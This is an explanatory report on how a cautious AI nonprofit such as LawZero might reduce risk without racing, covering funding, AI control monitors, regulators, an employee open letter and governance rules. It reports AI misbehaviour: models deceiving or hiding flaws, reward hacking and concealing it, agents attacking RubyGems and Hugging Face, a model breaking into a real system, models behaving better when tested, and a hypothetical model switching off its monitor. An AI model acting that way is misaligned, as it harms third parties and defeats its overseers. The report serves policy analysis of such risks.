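Building a frontier model takes money, chips and skilled staff, which mostly go to companies that are racing. A cautious developer might therefore have to choose between joining the race, as OpenAI did, and falling too far behind to affect how anyone else builds AI. Bengio told Fortune (2026) in January that many company leaders share his concerns, but that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic think they have to stay at the frontier to do any good. A small nonprofit probably can't keep building frontier models, but it may be able to reduce risk in other ways, some of which depend more on access to other developers' models than on having its own.

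### The gap in money and staff

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count Tom's Hardware published after their first-quarter results. Canada and Germany have committed up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) to LawZero, which is about what the four companies would spend in two and a half hours at the planned rate.

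This comparison exaggerates the gap, because much of the $725 billion pays for data centres that serve ordinary customers. The table adds closer comparisons.

| | US dollars | Multiple of LawZero's commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Donations to OpenAI in its first four years | $137 million | 0.7 |
| Canada and Germany's commitment to LawZero | A little over $200 million | 1 |
| Average raised by 29 new AI research companies | About $790 million | 4 |
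| OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 | About $5 billion | 25 |
| Total raised by Safe Superintelligence | $8 billion | 40 |
| Capital spending planned by the four companies for 2026 | $725 billion | 3,600 |

The figures for the 29 companies, which include Safe Superintelligence, come from a report by The Economist that Singh (2026) summarises in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

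Poleg estimates that the most expensive training run so far cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so LawZero's commitment might just cover one such run. But final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024. Even if a laboratory spent all of US$200 million on computing, dividing it the same way would leave about $20 million for the final run.

Staff are expensive too. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported in early 2025 that employees who left EleutherAI for companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had tripled or quadrupled their pay. That June, Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta replied that it had made offers on that scale only for a few senior jobs. Two bonuses of that size would use up nearly all of LawZero's commitment.

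Nonprofits can pay less because some researchers care about the mission. When Brockman was recruiting for OpenAI in 2015, he offered ten leading researchers a fraction of what Google or Microsoft would have paid, and nine accepted. But someone leaving Anthropic today might be giving up shares in a trillion-dollar company, which those nine were not.

LawZero's money lasts longer if it isn't trying to match the leading developers. At its launch it had 15 staff, and Bengio expected its first $30 million to last about 18 months, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025). At that rate, US$200 million would last ten years. LawZero will spend faster than that because it plans to hire more people and use far more computing, but it can afford several years of serious research.

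### Donors and investors

Bengio's estimate also implied that LawZero's launch money would run out around the end of 2026. Nonprofits have to keep persuading donors to give, often before they have many results to show. Unlike investors, donors who lose patience have no stake to sell to someone else and can only stop giving.

OpenAI has made this harder for other nonprofits. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that major foundations often ask her, "How do we know you won't pull an OpenAI?" The question is reasonable, since OpenAI's donors funded a charity and ended up helping to create one of the world's most valuable companies.

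Investors are willing to wait for products, as fewer than 35% of the new research companies in The Economist's count had released anything commercial. But a nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it has to change its legal form or turn investors down. OpenAI changed its legal form in 2019, while EleutherAI refused $100 million. LawZero turned to governments, but ministers have their own reasons to want quick results.

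Employees of AI companies could become another source of money. NPR estimates that Anthropic's employees hold shares worth $232 billion, so 0.1% of that would match the two governments' commitment to LawZero. These donors would also understand the research unusually well. But a nonprofit that expected more gifts of Anthropic shares would have a financial interest in the success of a company that is racing.

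Some philanthropists have invested in AI companies. Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, bought a stake in Anthropic in 2024 to help keep the company to its ethical commitments. The stake probably gave it little influence, since outside shareholders have almost no say at Anthropic. Omidyar's chief executive, Mike Kubzansky, has a more promising idea, which is for charities to fund AI's "seat belts and catalytic converters", such as systems for auditing models. He accepts that charities can't match companies' spending on data centres.

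### Safety methods that others adopt

Redwood Research, a small nonprofit in California, published an influential method in 2023 for using an AI that might be trying to deceive people. In its experiments, GPT-4 wrote computer programs, and a weaker model that the researchers trusted searched them for deliberately hidden flaws. The most suspicious programs went to a human, who had time to check only a few. Britain's AI Security Institute and several leading developers now work on this approach, called AI control. Redwood didn't need to build a frontier model because OpenAI sold access to one.

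OpenAI agrees that outsiders can contribute. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that the company has an advantage in research that needs frontier models and a lot of computing, but that companies have no such advantage in many other areas. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute created to fund independent research on making AI systems do what people intend. The fund has more than £27 million and typically grants between £50,000 and £1 million for work in fields including cryptography and game theory. It also offers researchers computing and, according to the Government of Canada (2025), access to private venture capital.

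OpenAI has no influence over who gets the grants, so its gift is useful evidence that it values outside research. But the gift is very small for OpenAI, which has committed 100,000 times as much to computing.

Developers are most likely to adopt a method that fits how they already train models, costs little to run and improves the product. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Leike, developed a way to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, hoping it would help the systems follow human intentions. The method later helped turn a language model into ChatGPT. It made models more polite and easier to direct, but it also helped start the commercial race.

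Bengio raises a similar objection to safety work inside companies, telling CBS News in November that even safety staff "in some ways, are contributing" to a dangerous race. Research published by a nonprofit can contribute too, because companies can use the results to release stronger models sooner. A nonprofit can at least choose methods that would be useful even if they never helped anyone sell a product.

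### A monitor for other developers' agents

LawZero wants its Scientist AI, which estimates probabilities instead of pursuing goals, to check the actions of other developers' agents. An independent monitor would be less likely than a company's own to share the agent's blind spots, if its maker trained it differently. A nonprofit that sold no agents would also lose no sales by making the monitor strict.

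To use the monitor, companies would have to let an outsider's software inspect confidential work. The software would probably run on the companies' own computers, both during internal tests and after release.

False alarms could make the monitor unpopular. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, ten of which are dangerous. A monitor that catches nine of the ten and wrongly blocks one harmless action in a thousand would raise about 1,009 alarms, fewer than 1% of them real. Staff might soon start approving everything it blocked. LawZero could make the monitor less sensitive, but then it would miss more dangerous actions.

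A good monitor could also lead companies to take more risks. If it stopped half of all dangerous actions and a company responded by running twice as many agents, as many dangerous actions would get through as before. Regulators could prevent some of this by requiring monitoring and separately limiting what agents may do.

### Showing that a safer design works

A laboratory could also show that safer AI is practical by building it. Bengio told CBS News that LawZero has shifted to shorter-term goals for this reason. It wants to show soon that its way of training AI avoids reward hacking, in which a system cheats to get a good score and may try to hide the cheating.

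Bengio compares today's AI training to rewarding drivers for arriving early while putting speed detectors along the road. Drivers learn where the detectors are and slow down only there. LawZero hopes to train an AI that behaves the same whether or not anyone is checking.

In a convincing test, researchers would train pairs of models on the same data with the same computing power, one by the usual method and the other by LawZero's. They would compare how often each model cheats and how well it does useful work, then repeat the test with larger models. If the safer models kept their advantage at larger sizes, other developers would have good reason to take the design seriously.

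LawZero doesn't need to reach the frontier to start this work, because weaker models already cheat, as Gray Swan's tests showed. A cheap model that did ordinary tasks honestly would be a valuable result. But companies could reply that the method would fail on stronger models, and LawZero might not have enough computing power to prove them wrong.

Even a successful demonstration might not persuade companies to switch. DeepSeek surprised the industry in early 2025 by claiming to have spent only about $6 million on training, and other developers quickly studied its methods, which could save them money. LawZero may have to persuade companies to adopt something that costs more or does less, which is much harder without a regulator or customers who insist on it.

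### Informing regulators

Lawmakers need technical advice from people who don't profit from the companies that lawmakers regulate. Biderman wants more experts who develop AI but have no financial stake in its success. METR does this kind of work. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in 2026 to join METR because he believed a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wants companies to report near misses and progress towards AI that improves itself, and to let independent assessors check whether they meet minimum standards (Rai, 2026, *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*).

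Published incidents reach lawmakers. In the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026), the sponsors of three state laws cited recent reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies, and called the behaviour a "warning shot". This shows that evidence can change what lawmakers discuss, but it doesn't yet show any effect on legal requirements.

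Bengio gave the same warning to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, saying in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that the companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions". He later wrote that Altman and Amodei had given very similar speeches. Company leaders can therefore alert governments to the danger too, but an independent expert is more useful when governments want to know whether a company's proposed solution works.

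This route fails if companies stop cooperating or tell outsiders too late. Rai reports that OpenAI's agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software, in May, but researchers didn't disclose this until September. Anthropic discovered in September that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into a real system in January, and then widened its review to about 481 million transcripts. A regulator relying on public information in June would have known about neither incident.

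### What a lag of a few months costs

A developer that refuses to race will usually be behind, but a few months matter more for some kinds of work than for others.

| Work | What has to be up to date | Likely cost of a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Safety methods | The models on which researchers test them | Small for theory, larger for methods that have to work on the newest models |
| Monitoring agents | The monitor's understanding of what agents are doing | Large if newer agents are good at disguising their actions |
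| Showing a safer design | An ordinary model of similar ability for comparison | Small as long as older models have the same faults |
| Informing regulators | Information about the leading companies | Almost none if the laboratory's own models are behind, but large if incident reports are late |

LawZero is further behind than this, since it has not published results from a trained Scientist AI of any size. Researchers who lack their own frontier model can rent access to a closed one, but they usually need open models to study what happens inside. Open models are already months behind the best closed ones, and a commenter on Silicon Continent, a newsletter about Europe's economy, thinks the gap is widening. The commenter, who claims to have co-written a European "CERN for AI" proposal, argues that Chinese models do worse in independent evaluations than their makers report. An unsigned comment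 isn't strong evidence, but falling further behind is a real risk for laboratories that depend on other people's open models.

The same reader no longer supports a publicly funded laboratory that competes at the frontier. The newsletter's writers don't want one either. They want Europe to stay "several tiers behind", mainly to keep some choice of suppliers. A laboratory that far behind would put little pressure on the leaders and could still supply ordinary models for comparison.

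A lag will be a bigger disadvantage if AI systems start doing most AI research. With faster progress, a six-month lag could leave a monitor much further behind the agents it checks than it does today.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Many people at the leading companies also want more time. In late July 2026, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. OpenAI had disclosed shortly before that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. An early version of the letter had 1,171 signatures, and the number later passed 1,300.

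The letter warned that AI might soon automate AI research and advance faster than people could understand or control it. It argued that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote separately that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

The letter didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Mowshowitz considered this one of its strengths in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, because people could support preparing for a slowdown without agreeing on whether to start one. The signatories included Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown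 in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the idea, while Meta declined to comment. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and now works at Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the tools before the government got involved.

The letter soon had political support. In *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition* (2026), Congressman Josh Gottheimer endorsed it and called for mandatory rules.

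The letter may also have influenced the companies. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training partly in response to it. But Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The companies had several reasons to act, so the letter's own effect is hard to judge. The letter also wasn't much of an employee revolt, since one company's chief executive had signed it.

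Developers that don't race could help build what the letter asks for. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies want neutral, government-backed guidance that could be used to verify that everyone was slowing down. Rivals that might not trust a verification system designed by OpenAI or Anthropic might accept one from a nonprofit that sells no models. Much of the work would concern chips and data centres, so the nonprofit wouldn't need a frontier model to do it.

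### Should safety researchers leave?

On 8 October, Bengio (2026) published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, which urges researchers at the leading companies to quit. He argues that safety work there isn't slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with getting the next model ready to ship. He doesn't expect adequate regulation in time, and he rejects each company's claim that it must win because nobody else would use the technology responsibly. He writes that LawZero and similar groups lack "time, and people like you".

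Bengio has an obvious interest here, since LawZero is hiring. He is also asking people to make a change he made himself after ChatGPT came out, when he concluded that he had been playing down the dangers so he could keep doing work he loved. He concedes that people inside the companies have far more information and resources than outsiders.

The case for staying rests on that concession. An employee can work on the strongest models and may spot a problem months before anyone outside hears of it. If the most worried people leave, their colleagues will make the same decisions without them. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on this problem, has stayed although he puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He says Anthropic is doing its best but has no plan for keeping superintelligence under control, according to Financial Express' *‘I resigned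 from Anthropic’* (2026).

Employees working inside an AI company may know about a danger without having the power to act on it or permission to talk about it. OpenAI's failure to act on the early signs of the Hugging Face attack, and its disputed dismissal of three safety researchers, show these limits.

Whether someone should stay at an AI company probably depends on their job. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, had helped train new models, so his work directly made the company's AI more capable. Bengio's argument is strongest for people like him. It is weaker for people who handle security or can delay a release, because a less careful replacement could do real harm. Researchers whose work doesn't need a company's unreleased models have less reason to stay.

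A small laboratory would also gain more from each person than a large company would lose. If 2% of the letter's signatories had joined LawZero, it would have gained about 26 people, more than its entire staff at launch. But LawZero couldn't afford to hire all 1,300 researchers. At its original spending per person, they would cost about $1.7 billion a year and use up the two governments' commitment in roughly six weeks. Most of those who followed Bengio's advice would need to work elsewhere, such as at universities, government institutes or independent evaluators like METR.

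## What rules would keep such a developer cautious?

A developer that starts out careful may later get new leaders, need more money or face a faster rival. Whether it stays careful then depends less on its legal form than on who holds specific powers, such as the power to dismiss the chief executive or refuse to release a model. Legal scholars disagree about whether these powers are usually too weak or sometimes too strong.

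### Why missions give way

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the way listed companies lose their social aims. Suppose a company avoids a profitable but polluting process, and its shares sell for $100. A bidder who plans to pollute offers $110. A shareholder who could decide the outcome alone might refuse. But someone with a tiny stake knows that refusing won't stop the takeover, and may as well take the extra $10. Directors who expect such a bid may adopt the polluting process first, to keep the share price too high for a bidder. The company can end up polluting even if most of its shareholders would rather it didn't.

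Hart and Zingales suggest taking power away from shareholders, for example through limits in the company's charter or a board like a charity's. OpenAI and Anthropic both did something similar. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), an unsigned chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that they guarded against the wrong people. Both gave shares to their employees and to the companies that supply their computing, whom the chapter calls "superstakeholders". These groups want profit as much as any shareholder does, and they can also halt a laboratory, employees by leaving and suppliers by switching off its servers.

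One remedy in the chapter is to give staff more shares if the company meets safety goals. But whoever sets the goals can make them easy, and research on similar environmental and social targets found that executives nearly always meet them. Such awards also usually pay out after three years, and the worst consequences of a researcher's work may take longer to appear.

Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, reply that people with the power to override investors may also overuse it. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it kept control of finances and operations but agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Several American states sold their Unilever securities in protest. The next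 year, Unilever gave the Israeli company everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The board had hurt Unilever and achieved the opposite of what it wanted. Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in the OpenAI board's failed dismissal of Altman.

Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and OpenAI fits it less well than the other. Fried and Reiter suggest that OpenAI may have become less safe because Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, two leaders with a reputation for caution, eventually left. But Sutskever later founded Safe Superintelligence, so his departure didn't necessarily make AI development less safe overall. Fried also discloses that he served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes. Fried and Reiter expect OpenAI's directors to be too timid rather than too bold in the near future, so they disagree with the drift argument mainly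 about the long run.

### Eight powers compared

| Power | Pressure it resists | How others can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing and removing directors | Investors who want a more commercial board | Staff threaten to leave, or the owner changes who may serve |
| Special voting shares | Takeovers and sales of new shares | The holder gives them up or sides with management |
| Locks on assets and mission | Selling the laboratory or rewriting its purpose | Managers reinterpret the purpose, or researchers take their knowledge elsewhere |
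| Funding without control | Investors' votes | The funder refuses the next payment |
| A stop decision outside management | Launch dates and sales targets | Managers withhold information |
| Protected dissent | Managers who want to hide bad news | Managers retaliate quietly, or staff fear for the value of their shares |
| Outside audit | The developer's wish to look safe | The developer chooses a lenient auditor, or the model recognises the test |
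| Public enforcement | A board that breaks its promises | Officials lack staff, expertise or political support |

### Directors, shares and locks

A board that can dismiss the chief executive can enforce a delay even if every investor objects, but owners can get around such a board without abolishing it. Fried and Reiter report that The Magnum Ice Cream Company, which now owns Ben & Jerry's, imposed a nine-year limit on the independent directors' service. This disqualified the chair and two others. When the company also required directors to sign its code of conduct, the remaining independent members resigned instead, leaving only two company appointees. The former directors are challenging these changes in court. An AI developer that wanted an independent board would therefore need to control who can change the rules for serving on it.

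A nonprofit that controls a board by holding most of the ordinary shares can lose control when the company issues more. If it owns 51 of a company's 100 shares and the company sells 20 new ones to investors, its stake falls to 42.5%. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, recommends a separate class of shares with a written right to elect a majority of the board, according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. New ordinary shares don't weaken that right. OpenAI's foundation would keep its power to choose the board even if it held only one of its special shares, though such shares keep a developer cautious only if their holder wants it to be.

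A mission lock requires someone else's consent before a company can change its stated purpose, and an asset lock stops it from selling or giving away what it owns for private gain. Both work well for a charity that owns a hospital, because the building stays if the managers leave. But much of an AI laboratory's value is its researchers' knowledge, and no lock can stop them from joining a rival. A mission lock also protects the wording of the mission better than its meaning, since managers can claim that an earlier release serves the mission.

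### Money without votes

Donations, loans and non-voting shares let a developer raise money without giving funders a say in who runs it. But a funder can still attach conditions to the next payment. SoftBank, for example, made new funding for OpenAI depend on the company removing its cap on profits.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes two kinds of debt that would make it expensive to abandon a mission. A company repays the first kind only if it misses its social goals. If a laboratory borrowed $1 billion this way and promised not to release a model against its testers' advice, breaking the promise would cost it $1 billion. The second kind is a cheap loan that turns into shares if the founders give up the mission, leaving the existing owners with a smaller part of the company.

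Few investors want to lend on these terms. The sums would also have to be enormous to influence a leading developer. At OpenAI's late-2026 revenue rate of about $50 billion a year, the company takes in $1 billion in roughly a week.

### Stopping, speaking up and checking

A developer can give a committee outside management the power to halt a release, or it can require the committee's signature before any release. With only the power to halt, a model is released if the committee does nothing. Requiring a signature is safer because the model can't be released until the committee signs, so managers who hide information from it delay their own release.

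Either version needs members who can understand the test results and own no shares in the company. It may also need clear limits. Fried and Reiter point out that many AI projects raise safety questions, so a veto over safety could affect much of the business. Managers would have more reason to get rid of a committee that interfered so widely.

The committee will often depend on employees to tell it what has gone wrong. California's 2025 act forbids frontier developers from punishing staff for reporting a serious danger, but it protects only staff who work on catastrophic risks. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous reports and pass those reports to their directors at least every quarter, though a quarterly report would have been too slow for the Hugging Face attack.

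Employees may also stay silent to protect their shares, even if they don't fear dismissal. Until 2024, OpenAI had departing staff sign agreements that put their vested shares at risk if they criticised the company. It dropped the practice after press reports. Even without such an agreement, someone with several million dollars in shares could lose money by giving a warning that turns out to be right.

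Outside auditors are less dependent on a developer than its own staff, unless the developer chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a way to make pollution auditors more independent. For a randomly selected group of factories, auditors were paid from a central fund and randomly assigned to factories, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported pollution much more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. AI developers could pay into a similar fund.

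AI auditors have a problem that factory emissions inspectors don't, because some models recognise tests and may behave better during them. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that even full access to a model doesn't solve this.

### Who can enforce a promise

Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose, and they need to own at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed, $2 million of its shares. The people an AI model might harm can't sue on those grounds. A court will accept almost any balance between profit and purpose if the directors were informed and had no conflict of interest.

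Anthropic's trust has a similar weakness, because only the company and its large, long-standing shareholders can sue the trustees. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that shareholders might sue a trustee who harmed the company, but would be unlikely to sue one who allowed unsafe but profitable work.

Charity law is a better foundation for enforcement because the attorneys general who enforce it have no shares to protect. But state attorneys general also supervise many other charities and have few AI experts on staff. They may also hesitate to confront one of their state's most valuable companies.

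A regulator is in a stronger position when a company needs its permission, because it can stop a product without first winning a lawsuit. Rost compared six ways of governing AI and called developers' voluntary commitments the weakest. Rost gave the top rating for accountability to the US Food and Drug Administration, which examines evidence on medical devices that use AI before they go on sale and can recall them later. These ratings are one researcher's judgements. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, which makes them much easier to test than a general-purpose model, and none of the devices used generative AI.

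### Foundations that own companies

Nonprofits have long controlled some large businesses in Northern Europe. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* counts more than 1,300 foundations in Denmark, about 400 of which own companies. Typically, a founder permanently gives a controlling stake to a foundation, whose board follows a written charter and elects some or all of the company's directors. Novo Nordisk, which makes diabetes and obesity drugs, and the brewer Carlsberg each have a controlling foundation and outside shareholders.

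Bosch, the German engineering group, has no outside investors. Fried and Reiter report that a charitable foundation owns about 94% of its shares but has no control, while a separate trust holds 93% of the votes. The trust therefore doesn't receive most of the profit, and the foundation that does can't press the company to earn more.

*Industrial foundations as long‐term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned Danish companies change owners and managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than others. They also score higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

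None of these outcomes measures safety. A company can last a century and still sell something dangerous, as tobacco companies have shown. Founders may also be more likely to leave a company to a foundation if it is already stable, which would explain some of the difference in survival.

Thomsen is close to the organisations he studies. He promoted foundation ownership in an article he wrote with Lüders, who was an executive at the Novo Nordisk Foundation (Lüders and Thomsen, 2024). The Carlsberg Foundation supports research on the same model, which it describes in *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations*. These ties don't make the findings wrong, and others can check low debt and long survival fairly easily. Claims about social benefits need more care. In *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*, Thomsen himself writes that better sustainability requires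 exceptional leadership as well as this form of ownership.

Most of these foundations also rarely have to choose between their purpose and profit. According to Sasin's *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2022), their typical goals are the company's survival, philanthropy and support for the founding family. The Novo Nordisk Foundation pays for medical research out of the company's profits, so it has a reason to keep the company profitable. Fried and Reiter contrast this with OpenAI's foundation, whose mission could require it to give up a profitable model.

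A foundation that controls a company can even push it to move faster. In October 2025, Novo Nordisk's chair and six other directors announced that they would leave after a disagreement with the foundation that had firmly controlled the company for decades. The company had been losing ground to an American rival, Eli Lilly, and the foundation wanted faster and broader changes in response.

### A six-month delay

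Suppose testers find that a laboratory's new model sometimes switches off the software that monitors it, and they need six months to fix the problem. The laboratory spends $300 million a month, earns $100 million a month and has $1 billion in the bank. A funder has promised another $2 billion but will withdraw if the model is late. The delay would use up $1.2 billion, so without the funder the laboratory would run out of money a month before the fix was finished.

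At **a nonprofit with commercial investors** and rules like OpenAI's, the safety committee can order the delay, and the directors must consider only the mission when deciding on safety. Investors can't outvote them. If the board gave in to the funder, an attorney general could object, but a court case might well last longer than six months. The board's biggest worry would be its own staff, who could threaten to join a rival if the delay made their shares less valuable. Showing them the test results immediately would improve its chance of keeping them.

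In a public benefit corporation with a trust, the directors could lawfully delay or release the model. A trust like Anthropic's can't order a delay, so it would have to persuade or replace the directors it elects, who might not be a majority. Under Anthropic's current voting rules, the founders would probably decide. If they wanted to wait, the funder could withdraw its money but couldn't take away their votes. If they wanted to release the model, the trust would have little chance of stopping them.

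A foundation-owned company with little debt might never have needed the funder. The foundation could also accept smaller dividends for a year. But if the company's charter required only a stable business and money for research, its board might reasonably conclude that losing $2 billion threatened both. The charter would have to state explicitly that safety comes first. Fried and Reiter add that Danish directors can be liable for negligently causing their company a loss, so they would be wise to get the testers' advice in writing.

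In a **treaty organisation**, the funder would be a member government. If the council needed a two-thirds vote to release the model, one impatient member couldn't force a release. The treaty could also require members to give a year's notice before leaving, which is longer than the delay. But governments can stop paying before they leave. The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it was leaving the World Health Organization and halted its funding straight away. Private companies might also be able to threaten to stop paying, since Petropoulos and colleagues want them to help fund a European laboratory.

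A cash reserve would help in every case. If the laboratory had to hold $1.2 billion before it began training a new model, it could afford the six-month delay without the funder's money. Even without a full reserve, it could get through the delay if it cut its spending by about 11%. A reserve rule is easy to write and audit, but it leaves less money for chips, and a rival without the rule could spend everything on its next model.

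### Rules that need rivals to follow them

A developer can adopt many of these protections on its own, including a reserve, a required signature before release, independent auditors and safe channels for staff. They work best against dangers from the developer's own models. For example, better monitoring at OpenAI could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, whatever Anthropic or Google did.

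A long pause achieves less if a rival releases a similar AI model during it. Fried and Reiter expect companies without such guardians to rush into profitable projects that more careful companies abandon. They may be too pessimistic about short delays, because even a few months can give others time to repair vulnerable software. But a developer can't control the industry's pace by slowing down. And an irrevocable promise to be safe helped in the earlier race model partly because only the winner could cause a disaster.

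Rules for the whole industry would also make a developer's own rules harder to defeat. OpenAI's employees could credibly threaten to leave in 2023 because Microsoft had offered to hire them. If Microsoft had needed the same safety approval before releasing a model, staff who disliked a delay would have gained less by moving. A funder that withdrew its money would have trouble finding a faster laboratory to invest in.

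Companies can't easily make these rules among themselves. Rivals that agree to delay their products may break competition law, and each would worry that the others were cheating. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concludes that people who think AI poses serious threats shouldn't leave the problem to private arrangements.

Until governments act, a developer could sign a promise to pause at a stated level of danger, binding only once certain rivals had signed it too. An outside body would decide whether both conditions had been met. The promise would barely restrict the developer before the rivals joined, and the developer couldn't later avoid pausing by deciding that its lead was too small.
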